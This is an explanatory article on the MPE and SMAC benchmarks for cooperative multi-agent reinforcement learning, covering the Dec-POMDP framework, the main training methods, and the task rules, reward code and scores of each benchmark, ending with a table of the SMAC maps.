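# The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and the Multi-Particle Environments: how two benchmarks came to dominate multi-agent reinforcement learning, and what they leave out

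## How teams of learning agents are trained and tested

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses what to do, such as the controller of a traffic signal, a delivery drone or a video game character. Much of the research concerns teams with a common goal, and researchers in this cooperative branch have relied heavily on two sets of test tasks. The Multi-Particle Environments (MPE, 2017) are simple two-dimensional games in which discs move, push, chase and signal. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC, 2019) is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit. Researchers now disagree about whether to keep these tasks, repair them, add others or move to a different kind of test.

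### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step an agent receives an observation, which may cover only part of the environment, and picks an action. The environment then changes and produces a reward, a number that scores what just happened. A run of steps from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones counted for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1.

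A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return. An action value, written $Q$, estimates the return from taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards. Agents explore to find out what untried actions are worth, often by acting at random some of the time.

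For a team, the standard mathematical model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as a tuple $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$:

- $I$ is the finite set of agents.
- $S$ is the set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment.
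- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$; one action from every agent makes up a joint action.
- $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action.
- $R$ gives the single reward that the whole team receives for a joint action in a state.
- $O_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive.
- $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to.
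- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Because no agent sees the full state, an agent generally does better if it remembers past observations. A recurrent policy carries a memory of them from step to step, while a memoryless policy uses only the current observation. Amato notes that memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse, though they do well where the problem is "not really partially observable" or where the past does not help with the decision. A memoryless policy's score therefore gives some indication of how partially observable a task really is.

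In a Markov game, each agent has its own reward function. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) uses the partially observable version, in which each agent maximises its own return. A Dec-POMDP is the special case of this version in which all agents have the same reward function.

### Common and conflicting interests

The effect of giving agents different rewards is easiest to see in two single-step games. In each, two players simultaneously choose A or B. One is a coordination game with payoffs from *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), and the other is a prisoner's dilemma with conventional payoffs. Each cell gives player 1's reward, then player 2's.

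| Player 1 | Player 2 | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A | B | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| B | A | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| B | B | 8, 8 | 3, 3 |

In the coordination game, both players want the same outcome, and the only problem is getting both to play B. If both currently play A, switching alone lowers the shared reward from 2 to 1, so they have to switch together. Once both play B, neither has a reason to switch.

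Agreeing on a plan does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because each player earns more by playing A whatever the other does. A player gets 5 instead of 3 if the other plays B, and 1 instead of 0 if the other plays A. Two players who each pursue their own reward therefore both play A and get 1 each, though both would prefer the outcome where both play B and get 3 each.

In a shared-reward task, such as the coordination game, all the learning agents receive the same reward, so their interests never conflict. In a mixed-motive task, such as the prisoner's dilemma, their interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a zero-sum task, such as two-player poker, one side's gain equals the other's loss.

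Shared-reward tasks make it easier to compare methods because the team's return is a single number, and higher is better. When agents' interests diverge, an agent's score depends on whom it plays against, and the experimenter has to choose the opponents. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a reason for concentrating on cooperative problems.

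### Why teams are hard to train

Even when agents share a reward, learning together creates problems that a single learner does not face. The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. But the others are learning too, so that environment keeps changing, a problem called non-stationarity. As a result, standard methods are no longer guaranteed to converge, and stored experience becomes outdated because the same action in the same situation no longer has the same consequences.

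A pair can get stuck this way in the coordination game. Suppose both players have settled on A but pick at random one step in ten. Each then has a partner who plays B only 5% of the time. A earns 1.95 on average against that partner and B earns 1.35, so both players keep learning that A is better. B becomes the better choice only when the partner plays it more than one time in eight.

A training method also has to work out how much each agent contributed to the team's reward, a problem known as credit assignment. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots lower the team's results on average, and the weaker player learns to stop shooting. The paper calls this the "lazy agent" problem. Credit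 assignment also gets noisier as teams grow. Lowe and colleagues analyse a game in which $N$ untrained agents each pick one of two actions and score only if all the choices match. The chance that an update estimated from a single attempt points in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$, so it is 256 times smaller for ten agents than for two.

Treating the team as a single agent that chooses the joint action could avoid both problems, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and ten such agents have ten billion. A single controller would also need every agent's observations at every step, which real teams with limited communication cannot always supply.

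### Training together, acting apart

Most current methods take a middle course called centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually happens in a simulator or a laboratory, where the learning algorithm can use all agents' observations and actions as well as the true state. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations alone. The idea came from the planning literature, and Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined it. He counts as centralised training any use of information or coordination that agents will lack at execution time. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this remains the dominant approach to cooperative tasks.

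Seven methods recur in the literature on the two benchmarks. In some, agents choose actions using learned action values, and in the others they learn a policy explicitly.

**Independent Q-learning** is a value-based method that doesn't use centralised training. Each agent learns action values from its own observations and picks the action with the highest value. Rashid and colleagues note that the method has no convergence guarantee but is often a surprisingly strong baseline.

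**VDN** (value-decomposition networks), a method by Sunehag and colleagues, learns the team's action value as a sum of per-agent values, $Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i$. Training fits the sum to the team reward, so it needs no individual rewards. Because the sum is largest when every term is largest, each agent can maximise its own term without consulting the others. Learning a team's value from per-agent values is called value decomposition.

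**QMIX**, from Rashid and colleagues, replaces the sum with a learned mixing network whose weights depend on the true state. The network can take any shape that satisfies a monotonicity condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

QMIX keeps the weights of its mixing network non-negative so that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. This condition guarantees that the agents' separate best choices together form the best joint choice. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network.

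QMIX can represent more than sums of the agents' separate values, and this matters even in tiny problems. Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game in which one agent's first move decides which of two games the pair plays next. The first pays 7 whatever they do. The second pays 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. No sum of separate values can reproduce the second game's payoffs. VDN, which uses such a sum, estimated that game's best payoff at 6.51, so its agents chose the first game and earned 7. QMIX learned the correct value and earned 8.

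Monotonicity rules out any value function in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. In the coordination game in the table, for example, each agent should match the other's choice of A or B, but QMIX must give each agent a single ranking of the two actions. It therefore cannot represent all four payoffs, although Rashid and colleagues show that it still finds the best joint action in this case. With harsher penalties for a mismatch, the same limitation can lead a team to choose the wrong joint action.

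The remaining methods are actor-critic methods, which learn policies directly. The policy, or "actor", chooses actions, and a value function, or "critic", scores them during training only.

**COMA**, introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017), addresses credit assignment. It trains one critic on the state and the joint action. An agent's credit is the value of the team's joint action minus the average value over the actions that agent could have taken, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Suppose both players in the coordination game choose B, which has a value of 8, and player 1 was equally likely to choose A or B. The average is 4.5, so player 1's credit is 3.5.

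**MADDPG** (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), Lowe and colleagues' method, gives each agent its own critic, which takes all agents' observations and actions as input. Because the critics are separate, agents can have different rewards, so the method can also be used for mixed-motive and zero-sum tasks. The published experiments used memoryless policies. Amato reports that neither MADDPG nor COMA is still widely used, though centralised critics are.

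IPPO and MAPPO both adapt proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent method that limits how far each update can move the policy. In IPPO (independent PPO), each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations, while in MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) the critic also receives global information. Implementations of both commonly let all agents share one network, which is a mild form of centralised training.

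In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020), Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues found that IPPO matched or beat QMIX on several of the hard StarCraft battles, even though in theory it should suffer from all the weaknesses of independent learning. Yu, Velu and colleagues, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021), found both PPO variants at least as good as QMIX on most of the battles. PPO may do well because it limits the size of each update, which keeps the other agents from changing too abruptly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also conclude that the obstacles that defeat independent learners in small matrix games seem to be absent from those battles.

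### What a benchmark is for

Theory offers little help in choosing among these methods. Amato points out that solving a Dec-POMDP optimally is essentially doubly exponential in the worst case. Every practical method is therefore an approximation, and researchers have to run the methods to find out which ones work. To compare results, they need a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks and a score.

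Single-agent reinforcement learning had a shared benchmark in the Arcade Learning Environment, which turns Atari 2600 console games into learning tasks with the change in game score as the reward. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wanted tasks varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble practical problems, and made by an independent party so that experimenters could not build in their own bias. They tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games, but its performance fell sharply on the unseen ones. This is environment overfitting, where tuning a method to particular tasks produces scores that overstate how well it works elsewhere.

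When *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) examined how researchers were using the games, hundreds of papers had appeared, but their scores were often not comparable. Some researchers ended a training episode when the player lost a life, and others when the game was over. Some abandoned the original split and tuned their settings on the whole suite or on each game separately. The games were also fully deterministic, so an agent could score highly with an open-loop policy, which ignores observations and replays a memorised sequence of actions. To fix this, Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one.

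Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that the Atari games remain useful for learning why methods work, even if they no longer distinguish good methods from better ones. Many researchers by then considered the games no longer useful. The paper also shows that the ranking of two well-known methods can change with the subset of games chosen.

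Samvelyan and colleagues took the Arcade Learning Environment as a model for SMAC. They complained in 2019 that most papers on cooperative MARL used one-off toy problems, some of them tuned to the algorithm being tested, which made real progress hard to measure. They listed the particle games that Lowe and colleagues had released with MADDPG among the existing simple testbeds.

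## The tasks in the Multi-Particle Environments

The particle games began as a setting for research on language. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, asked whether agents with no exposure to human language would develop a simple one if they needed it to cooperate. The agents moved on a two-dimensional plane with coloured landmarks. Each had a private goal, such as getting another agent to a certain landmark, which the other agent could not observe. At every step an agent could move, turn its gaze and emit one of 20 symbols with no preset meaning. All the agents shared one reward and one policy.

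Each agent had its own randomly rotated frame of reference, so "the top landmark" would have meant nothing to a partner. The agents came to use separate symbols for landmark colours, for actions and, in larger groups, for one another. They typically sent the symbol for "go" first, because the listener could start moving before it learned the destination. On test episodes, teams with symbols scored −0.39, while teams without them headed for the middle of all the landmarks and scored −0.92. When Mordatch and Abbeel disabled the symbols but let agents see each other, the agents pointed with their gaze or led the way. If the recipient could neither see nor hear its partner, the partner pushed it to the target.

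Lowe and colleagues, including Mordatch and Abbeel, reused this world later in 2017 to test MADDPG. They let agents differ in their observations, actions, policies and rewards. Giving agents different rewards made competitive tasks possible. The code for this work, OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*, is the original version of what researchers now call MPE.

### Discs, landmarks and messages

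Agents and landmarks are discs on a plane without walls. They typically start at random positions in a square two units wide, and an episode lasts 25 steps by default. At each step, an agent that can move pushes itself left, right, up or down, or does nothing, and friction removes a quarter of its velocity. In most of the tasks, an agent that keeps pushing in one direction approaches a speed of 0.2 units per step and crosses the starting square in about 13 steps. An episode is therefore long enough to reach any landmark but leaves little time to change plans. When two solid discs overlap, a spring-like force pushes them apart. In some tasks, collisions are off and the discs pass through each other.

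Some agents can also send a message at each step, which the listening agents receive in their next observation. An observation is a short list of numbers, mostly the positions of landmarks and other agents relative to the observer. Agents can see at any distance, but they usually lack one fact, such as which landmark is the target.

### The nine original tasks

OpenAI's release contains nine tasks. Several go by two names, one from the paper by Lowe and colleagues and one from the code.

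| Task | Name in the code | Agents by default | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, or Spread | `simple_spread` | 3 | Shared |
| Cooperative communication, or speaker-listener | `simple_speaker_listener` | 1 speaker, 1 listener | Shared |
| Reference | `simple_reference` | 2 | Shared |
| Predator-prey, or Tag | `simple_tag` | 3 predators, 1 prey | Shared among predators, opposed to the prey |
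| Physical deception | `simple_adversary` | 2 teammates, 1 adversary | Shared in the team, opposed to the adversary |
| Keep-away | `simple_push` | 1 agent, 1 adversary | Opposed |
| Covert communication | `simple_crypto` | Alice, Bob and Eve | Shared by Alice and Bob, opposed to Eve |
| World communication | `simple_world_comm` | 4 predators, 2 prey | Shared among predators, opposed to the prey |
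| Simple | `simple` | 1 | One agent only |

In Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. The agents aren't assigned landmarks, so they have to divide them up. Each agent observes 18 numbers: its own velocity and position, the relative positions of all the landmarks and both teammates, and four slots for messages, which are always zero because agents in Spread can't send messages.

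Speaker-listener splits the information between two agents. The speaker cannot move and observes only the colour of the target landmark. The listener observes its own velocity, the positions of three landmarks and the speaker's latest message, which can be one of three symbols. Both agents receive a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the listener and the target. The listener does not observe colours, but the landmarks always appear in the same order in its observation, so a symbol can come to mean "the first landmark".

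In Reference, two agents can each move and send one of ten symbols. Each observes the other's target, but not its own target or the other's position. They share a reward that falls as the sum of their squared distances from their targets grows.

In Tag, three predators chase one prey around two large obstacles. The prey's top speed is 30% higher, so a lone predator cannot catch it in open space. Every agent observes all the positions, and the predators also observe the prey's velocity. Each time a predator touches the prey, every predator receives a reward of 10 and the prey loses 10. The prey also loses reward for leaving the arena, since otherwise it could run away in a straight line forever.

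In physical deception, two teammates and an adversary move on a plane with two landmarks, and only the teammates observe which one is the target. The team's reward is the adversary's distance from the target minus the nearest teammate's distance from it. The adversary's reward falls as its squared distance from the target grows. Only one teammate has to reach the target, so the other can stand on the second landmark as a decoy. If both went to the target, the adversary could follow them.

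Keep-away also has a target that the adversary has to infer. The agent's reward is minus its distance from the target. The adversary's reward is the agent's distance minus its own, so it does best by pushing the agent away and taking its place. OpenAI's task list mentions one landmark, but the code creates two, and with only one the adversary would have nothing to infer.

In covert communication, Alice has to send Bob one of two messages over a channel that Eve also receives, and none of the agents move. Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve lacks. Their reward is Eve's error in reconstructing the message minus Bob's error, while Eve's reward is the negative of her own error. Alice therefore has to encode the message so that the signal is useless without the key.

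World communication extends Tag with food for the prey and two forests. Agents outside a forest can't see an agent inside it, except for a lead predator, which sees everyone and can send messages to the other predators. World communication is the only one of the nine tasks in which an agent can disappear from view during an episode. Simple has one agent that moves to one landmark, and researchers use it for debugging.

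Five of the eight multi-agent tasks pit one side against another, and in physical deception and covert communication, agents win by misleading or excluding an opponent. The Farama Foundation's documentation for the maintained version of *MPE* classes these five as adversarial but notes that they are not always perfectly zero-sum. In physical deception, for instance, a teammate that moves closer to the target gains reward without reducing the adversary's reward. Still, the opposing sides have little to gain from cooperating, unlike the players in the prisoner's dilemma. MPE covers shared interests and direct conflict much better than it covers situations where interests partly overlap.

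### One step of Spread, with numbers

In OpenAI's code, the reward for Spread has two parts. For agent $i$,

$$r_i = -\sum_{\text{landmarks } l} \min_{j} d(j, l) \; - \; c_i,$$

where $d(j,l)$ is the distance from agent $j$ to landmark $l$ and $c_i$ is the number of collisions that the code counts for agent $i$. The first part depends only on the closest agent to each landmark. The code then adds up the three agents' rewards and gives every agent the total.

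Suppose the three landmarks lie on a line at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the agents are on it at −0.7, 0.1 and 0.3. The distances from each landmark to its nearest agent are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.7. Each agent has a radius of 0.15, so two agents collide when their centres are less than 0.3 apart. The second and third agents collide because they are 0.2 apart.

The loop that counts collisions does not skip the agent itself, and an agent is always at distance zero from itself, so every agent loses an extra point at every step. The rewards are therefore −1.7, −2.7 and −2.7 instead of the expected −0.7, −1.7 and −1.7, and each agent receives the total, −7.1.

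If the third agent then moves to the last landmark, the distances fall to 0.1, 0.1 and 0, no agents overlap, and each agent receives −3.6. Of that, −3 comes from the self-collisions. No action can avoid this constant penalty, so it does not change which behaviour is best, but it means that even a perfect team scores −75 over a 25-step episode.

### What MADDPG achieved in 2017

Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG mainly with independent learning by DDPG, the single-agent method it extends. The gap was widest on speaker-listener. After 25,000 training episodes, the MADDPG listener reached the target 84.0% of the time and the DDPG listener 32.0%. Four other standard methods scored between 13.6% and 24.8%. In the failed runs the listener ignored the speaker and went to the middle of the landmarks, much as Mordatch and Abbeel's teams without symbols had done. Lowe and colleagues attribute this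 to an inconsistent learning signal. When the speaker sends the right symbol but the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker loses reward for a correct message. In line with this, they found that traditional policy-gradient methods could learn an easier version in which the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's observation in one step. Those methods also succeeded when the starting positions were fixed and evenly spread.

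On Spread, the difference between MADDPG and DDPG was small. With three agents, the average distance from the landmarks was 1.767 for MADDPG and 1.858 for DDPG, though MADDPG had fewer collisions per episode (0.209 against 0.375). With six agents, the distances were 3.345 and 3.350. Lowe and colleagues trained each method only three times on this task, so the distances are weak evidence that MADDPG covers landmarks better.

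For the contests, they trained each side with each method and played every pairing. In the table below, "team" means the predators in Tag, the two teammates in physical deception, and Alice and Bob in covert communication.

| Team | Opponent | Tag: touches per episode | Deception: team / adversary reaches target | Covert: Bob / Eve decodes message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 11.0 | 94.4% / 39.2% | 96.5% / 52.1% |
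| MADDPG | DDPG | 16.1 | 92.2% / 16.4% | 96.8% / 44.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 10.3 | 68.9% / 59.0% | 65.3% / 64.3% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 9.4 | 74.7% / 38.6% | 92.7% / 67.6% |

MADDPG did better than DDPG, by a margin that depended on the opponent. Against DDPG prey, replacing DDPG predators with MADDPG predators raised the number of touches from 9.4 to 16.1. Against MADDPG prey, the same change raised it only from 10.3 to 11.0. In covert communication, Eve guesses between two messages, so chance is 50%. Alice held Eve to about chance when trained with MADDPG, but leaked information when trained with DDPG, whichever algorithm Eve used. Physical deception became much harder for DDPG with four teammates and four landmarks. When both sides used DDPG, the team reached the target in 18.4% of episodes and the adversary in 35.8%. When both used MADDPG, the team reached it in 81.5% and the adversary in 28.3%.

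Lowe and colleagues also noticed that competing agents can overfit to the particular opponents they train against. To reduce this, they trained a small ensemble of policies for each agent and picked one at random for each episode. In physical deception, an adversary with a single policy spent 4.25 frames per episode at the target against a single-policy team, while an adversary with an ensemble spent 5.55. When the team also had an ensemble, the figure fell to 4.44. The benefit was much smaller in keep-away, where the adversary's time at the target rose from 7.94 frames to 8.35.

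These experiments established MADDPG as a baseline and the particle games as a testbed for it. They are weaker evidence that the games measure cooperation in general. MADDPG's gains were largest in games where one agent needed information that another had or where an opponent was adapting, and smallest on Spread, which has neither feature.

### Later versions and incomparable scores

OpenAI has archived its code for the Multi-Particle Environments and directs users to the version in PettingZoo, a library that gives multi-agent tasks a common programming interface (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI now recommends its own version only for comparison with results obtained on it. The Farama Foundation, which maintains PettingZoo, made actions in its version discrete by default instead of continuous and changed some rewards and observations.

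Spread shows what this does to scores. The PettingZoo code, in the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, no longer counts self-collisions, and it weights the two parts of the reward:

$$r_i = -(1-\lambda) \sum_{l} \min_j d(j,l) \; - \; \lambda\, c_i.$$

The weight $\lambda$, named `local_ratio`, is 0.5 by default. With this setting, agents no longer receive the sum of everyone's rewards, and an agent that collides earns less than one that does not, so Spread in PettingZoo is not strictly a shared-reward task. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 makes the reward fully shared but removes the penalty for collisions. An environment wrapper in MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning library, sets $\lambda$ to 0.

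The table below gives the rewards for the two steps above under each of the three reward rules. Where the agents' rewards differ, the table lists them in order.

| Reward rule | Second and third agents collide | Third agent has moved to its landmark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | −7.1 each | −3.6 each |
| PettingZoo, default | −0.35, −0.85, −0.85 | −0.1 each |
| PettingZoo, $\lambda = 0$ | −0.7 each | −0.2 each |

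The scores in the first two rows can be converted into each other. PettingZoo's three default rewards for the first step add up to −2.05, and adding 3 to the original's −7.1 and halving the result gives the same number. A reader can do this conversion only if a paper states which code it used, what $\lambda$ was, and whether its scores are sums or averages over agents. Scores for $\lambda = 0$ can't be converted this way, because they don't include collisions.

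Researchers also change the number of agents. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new form of extra training reward on PettingZoo's Spread with five agents and continuous actions. It reported a return of −24.5 for MADDPG and −18.8 for its own method. Under OpenAI's original rule, a five-agent team could not come near either figure, because it would lose 125 points per episode to self-collisions alone. Comparisons within such a paper are sound if every method runs on the same settings, as in *MAGIC*, but comparisons between papers need more care. *MAGIC* also included a task with opponents but scored only the return of the cooperating agents that the researchers controlled, so even a contest can be reduced to a single team score.

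The tasks have since moved again. PettingZoo dropped them in April 2026, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), and they now have their own package, MPE2. The Farama Foundation's *MPE2 Documentation* lists twelve tasks, the original nine plus Simple Line, Simple Formation and Collect Treasure. The foundation's current *Simple Spread* page also describes new options for Spread. One drops the collision penalty early in training and restores it later. Another limits each agent's view to its nearest teammates or landmarks. The foundation says Spread is generally still solvable this way, since agents can learn to cover nearby landmarks without seeing the rest. A third ends the episode once the team has covered every landmark, so that negative rewards do not keep accumulating until step 25. These options are off by default, but the task is still called `simple_spread_v3`,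 as it was in PettingZoo, so readers cannot tell from the name and version number alone which rules produced a score.

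## The maps in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment. In a normal match, players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies to defeat an opponent. Macromanagement covers the economy and overall strategy, and micromanagement covers the control of individual units in a fight. SMAC tests only micromanagement. Each map starts with two small armies already on the field. Learning agents control one army, with one agent per unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the other.

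Samvelyan and colleagues chose fights because they have the structure of a multi-agent problem. An army consists of separate units, each with its own position, health and weapons, and it wins by coordinating them. Micromanagement is also hard to master. Amateurs and professionals practise it separately from the rest of the game, and Blizzard's *StarCraft Master* challenge missions inspired some of the SMAC maps.

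DeepMind's AlphaStar played the full game, including its economy. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a grandmaster-level agent that can beat professional players. But AlphaStar is a single controller that gives orders to every unit, much as a human player does. SMAC doesn't allow a single controller, and each unit has to act on what it can observe from its own position. A high SMAC score therefore doesn't suggest that a method could play StarCraft II, and Samvelyan and colleagues didn't intend the benchmark for that purpose. AlphaStar's success is likewise little evidence about teams whose members have to act separately.

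### What a unit observes and what it can do

SMAC builds a separate observation for each agent from the game's list of units, with their health and coordinates, rather than from images. An agent observes only what lies within a distance of 9 from its own unit. For each ally and enemy in that range, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type. A shield is extra protection that some units have, and it grows back if the unit avoids damage for a while. SMAC can also include the last actions of visible allies and the height and walkability of eight nearby points, but the baseline experiments left these out.

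In most of the Multi-Particle Environments, an agent can see everyone at any distance. In SMAC, a unit that leaves an agent's sight range disappears from its observation, and the agent can't tell whether a missing teammate is far away or dead.

An agent can move north, south, east or west, stop, or attack a chosen enemy. A dead unit has only a "no-op" action, which does nothing. Including no-op, there are six actions plus one for each enemy, so an agent has 7 actions on the map with a single enemy and 70 on the map with 64. Medivacs, which are flying healers, choose an ally to heal instead of an enemy to attack.

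Agents can see enemies within a range of 9 but can attack only those within a range of 6, so an agent that sees a distant enemy has to walk closer before it can attack. Without this limit, an agent could order an attack on a distant enemy and the game's built-in commands would walk the unit there. Both ranges are the same for every unit and may differ from those in the ordinary game.

At each step SMAC also supplies a mask, a list of the valid actions. If the nearest enemy is 7 units away, the mask rules out every attack. The algorithm chooses only among the remaining actions, so it doesn't waste training on invalid ones.

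In the ordinary game, an idle unit that comes under attack fires back without an order. For SMAC, Samvelyan and colleagues gave the agents modified copies of the units that don't do this, so the agents have to order their own attacks. The enemy units still fire back automatically.

During training, the algorithm can also use the global state. This contains the positions and features of all units on the map, the energy of the Medivacs and the last actions of all agents. It also contains each allied unit's cooldown, which is the time until it can attack again. During testing, the agents don't have this state, and an agent's observations don't include even its own cooldown.

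### The opponent and the clock

The scripted enemy AI is set to "very difficult" and orders its army to attack at the start of every episode. Its hand-written rules don't change during training, so the non-stationarity in SMAC comes from teammates who are still learning, not from the enemy.

Rashid and colleagues count randomness among SMAC's challenges because the enemy's behavior varies between runs, as does the waiting time between shots. However, each map always has the same units in the same starting positions, and Ellis and colleagues later found that teams could win on many maps without observing the fight.

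An episode ends when one army is dead or time runs out. Running out of time counts as a defeat, so a team can't avoid defeat by running away. D4MARL's documentation page *StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC)* lists time limits of 150 steps for `6h_vs_8z`, 180 for `MMM2` and 400 for `corridor`.

### Focus fire, with numbers

A wounded unit shoots as well as a healthy one, so a team reduces the enemy's fire only by killing units. Teams therefore use focus fire, in which several units attack the same enemy until it dies and then move on to the next. This can waste shots through overkill, which is damage beyond what the kill requires.

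Suppose five marines fight five marines. According to Altered Gamer's *Starcraft 2 Marine Guide*, a marine has 45 hit points and no armour and does 6 damage per shot. The upgrade figures on the StarCraft Wiki agree, since an upgrade worth 10 hit points brings a marine to 55 and the first weapon upgrade raises its damage to 7. Seven shots do 42 damage, so a marine dies on the eighth.

The table counts the shots the enemy fires under three simplifying assumptions: all marines fire once per round, an enemy still fires in the round in which it dies, and the learning team loses no marines.

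| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread fire | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | | | 40 |
| Plain focus fire | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Focus fire without overkill | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | | | 26 |

With spread fire, each marine shoots at a different enemy, and all five enemies survive until the eighth round. With plain focus fire, the whole team shoots at one target. The first round leaves it with 15 hit points, so three more shots would kill it, but all five marines fire again and waste two. Each kill therefore takes two full rounds. A team that avoids overkill uses three marines to finish the first target in round two while the other two start on the next enemy.

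Forty shots are enough to kill all five of the learning team's marines, but 30 or 26 can kill at most three. The advantage is even larger in a real fight, because a team that takes fewer hits keeps more marines alive to shoot.

Avoiding overkill is harder for separate agents than for one controller. In the second round, all five marines may see the same wounded enemy, but three must shoot at it and two must shoot at another. They can't send each other messages, so they have to learn during training who does what.

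Rashid and colleagues tested how well a team could do with focus fire alone. Their script picked the closest enemy, attacked it with every unit until it died, then picked the next one. Although the script ignored the limits on what units can see, its win rate was 0% on nine of the 14 maps.

### Damage, kills and wins

The official score on a map is the win rate, the percentage of test episodes that the team wins. For training, SMAC offers two rewards. The sparse reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with nothing before the end. The default is a shaped reward, which agents receive during the fight. They get one point for each hit point of damage they do, 10 for each kill and 200 for winning. SMAC then scales these rewards so that the most a team can receive on any map is about 20.

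In the five-marine fight, the enemy has 225 hit points, so the maximum reward before scaling is 225 + 50 + 200 = 475. After scaling, the bonus for each kill is 0.42 and the bonus for winning is 8.4. A team that kills four enemies but never damages the fifth loses the fight and still earns 180 + 40 = 220 points, which scales to 9.3, almost half of the maximum.

The shaped reward makes learning easier because agents quickly learn that hitting enemies is good. It can also teach them to settle for doing damage instead of winning. In the baseline experiments, agents lost no reward when their own units took damage, so staying alive mattered only because it let them do more damage later and perhaps win.

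Samvelyan and colleagues allow researchers to change the reward settings but strongly discourage tuning a different reward for each map. They forbid changes to the maps, the time limits and the difficulty of the scripted AI.

### The 14 maps

When Samvelyan and colleagues presented SMAC at a conference on multi-agent systems in May 2019, it had 22 maps. The final version of their paper has 14, of which 13 come from the original list and `1c3s5z` is new. The nine maps left out of the final version are still in the code.

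Most names give the number and type of units on each side, so `3s_vs_5z` puts three Stalkers against five Zealots. In maps such as `2s3z`, both armies are the same. `MMM2` stands for Marines, Marauders and a Medivac. Zealots and Zerglings must reach an enemy to hurt it, and Banelings run at their targets and explode. A Spine Crawler is a defensive structure. The other fighting units in the table shoot from a distance.

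| Map | Learning team | Enemy | Actions per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Symmetric** | | | |
| `2s3z` | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same | 11 |
| `3s5z` | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 14 |
| `1c3s5z` | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same | 15 |
| **Asymmetric** | | | |
| `5m_vs_6m` | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | 12 |
| `10m_vs_11m` | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | 17 |
| `27m_vs_30m` | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 36 |
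| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 15 |
| `MMM2` | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 18 |
| **Micro-trick** | | | |
| `2s_vs_1sc` (alternating fire) | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | 7 |
| `3s_vs_5z` (kiting) | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | 11 |
| `6h_vs_8z` (focus fire) | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | 14 |
| `bane_vs_bane` (positioning) | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same | 30 |
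| `2c_vs_64zg` (positioning) | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 70 |
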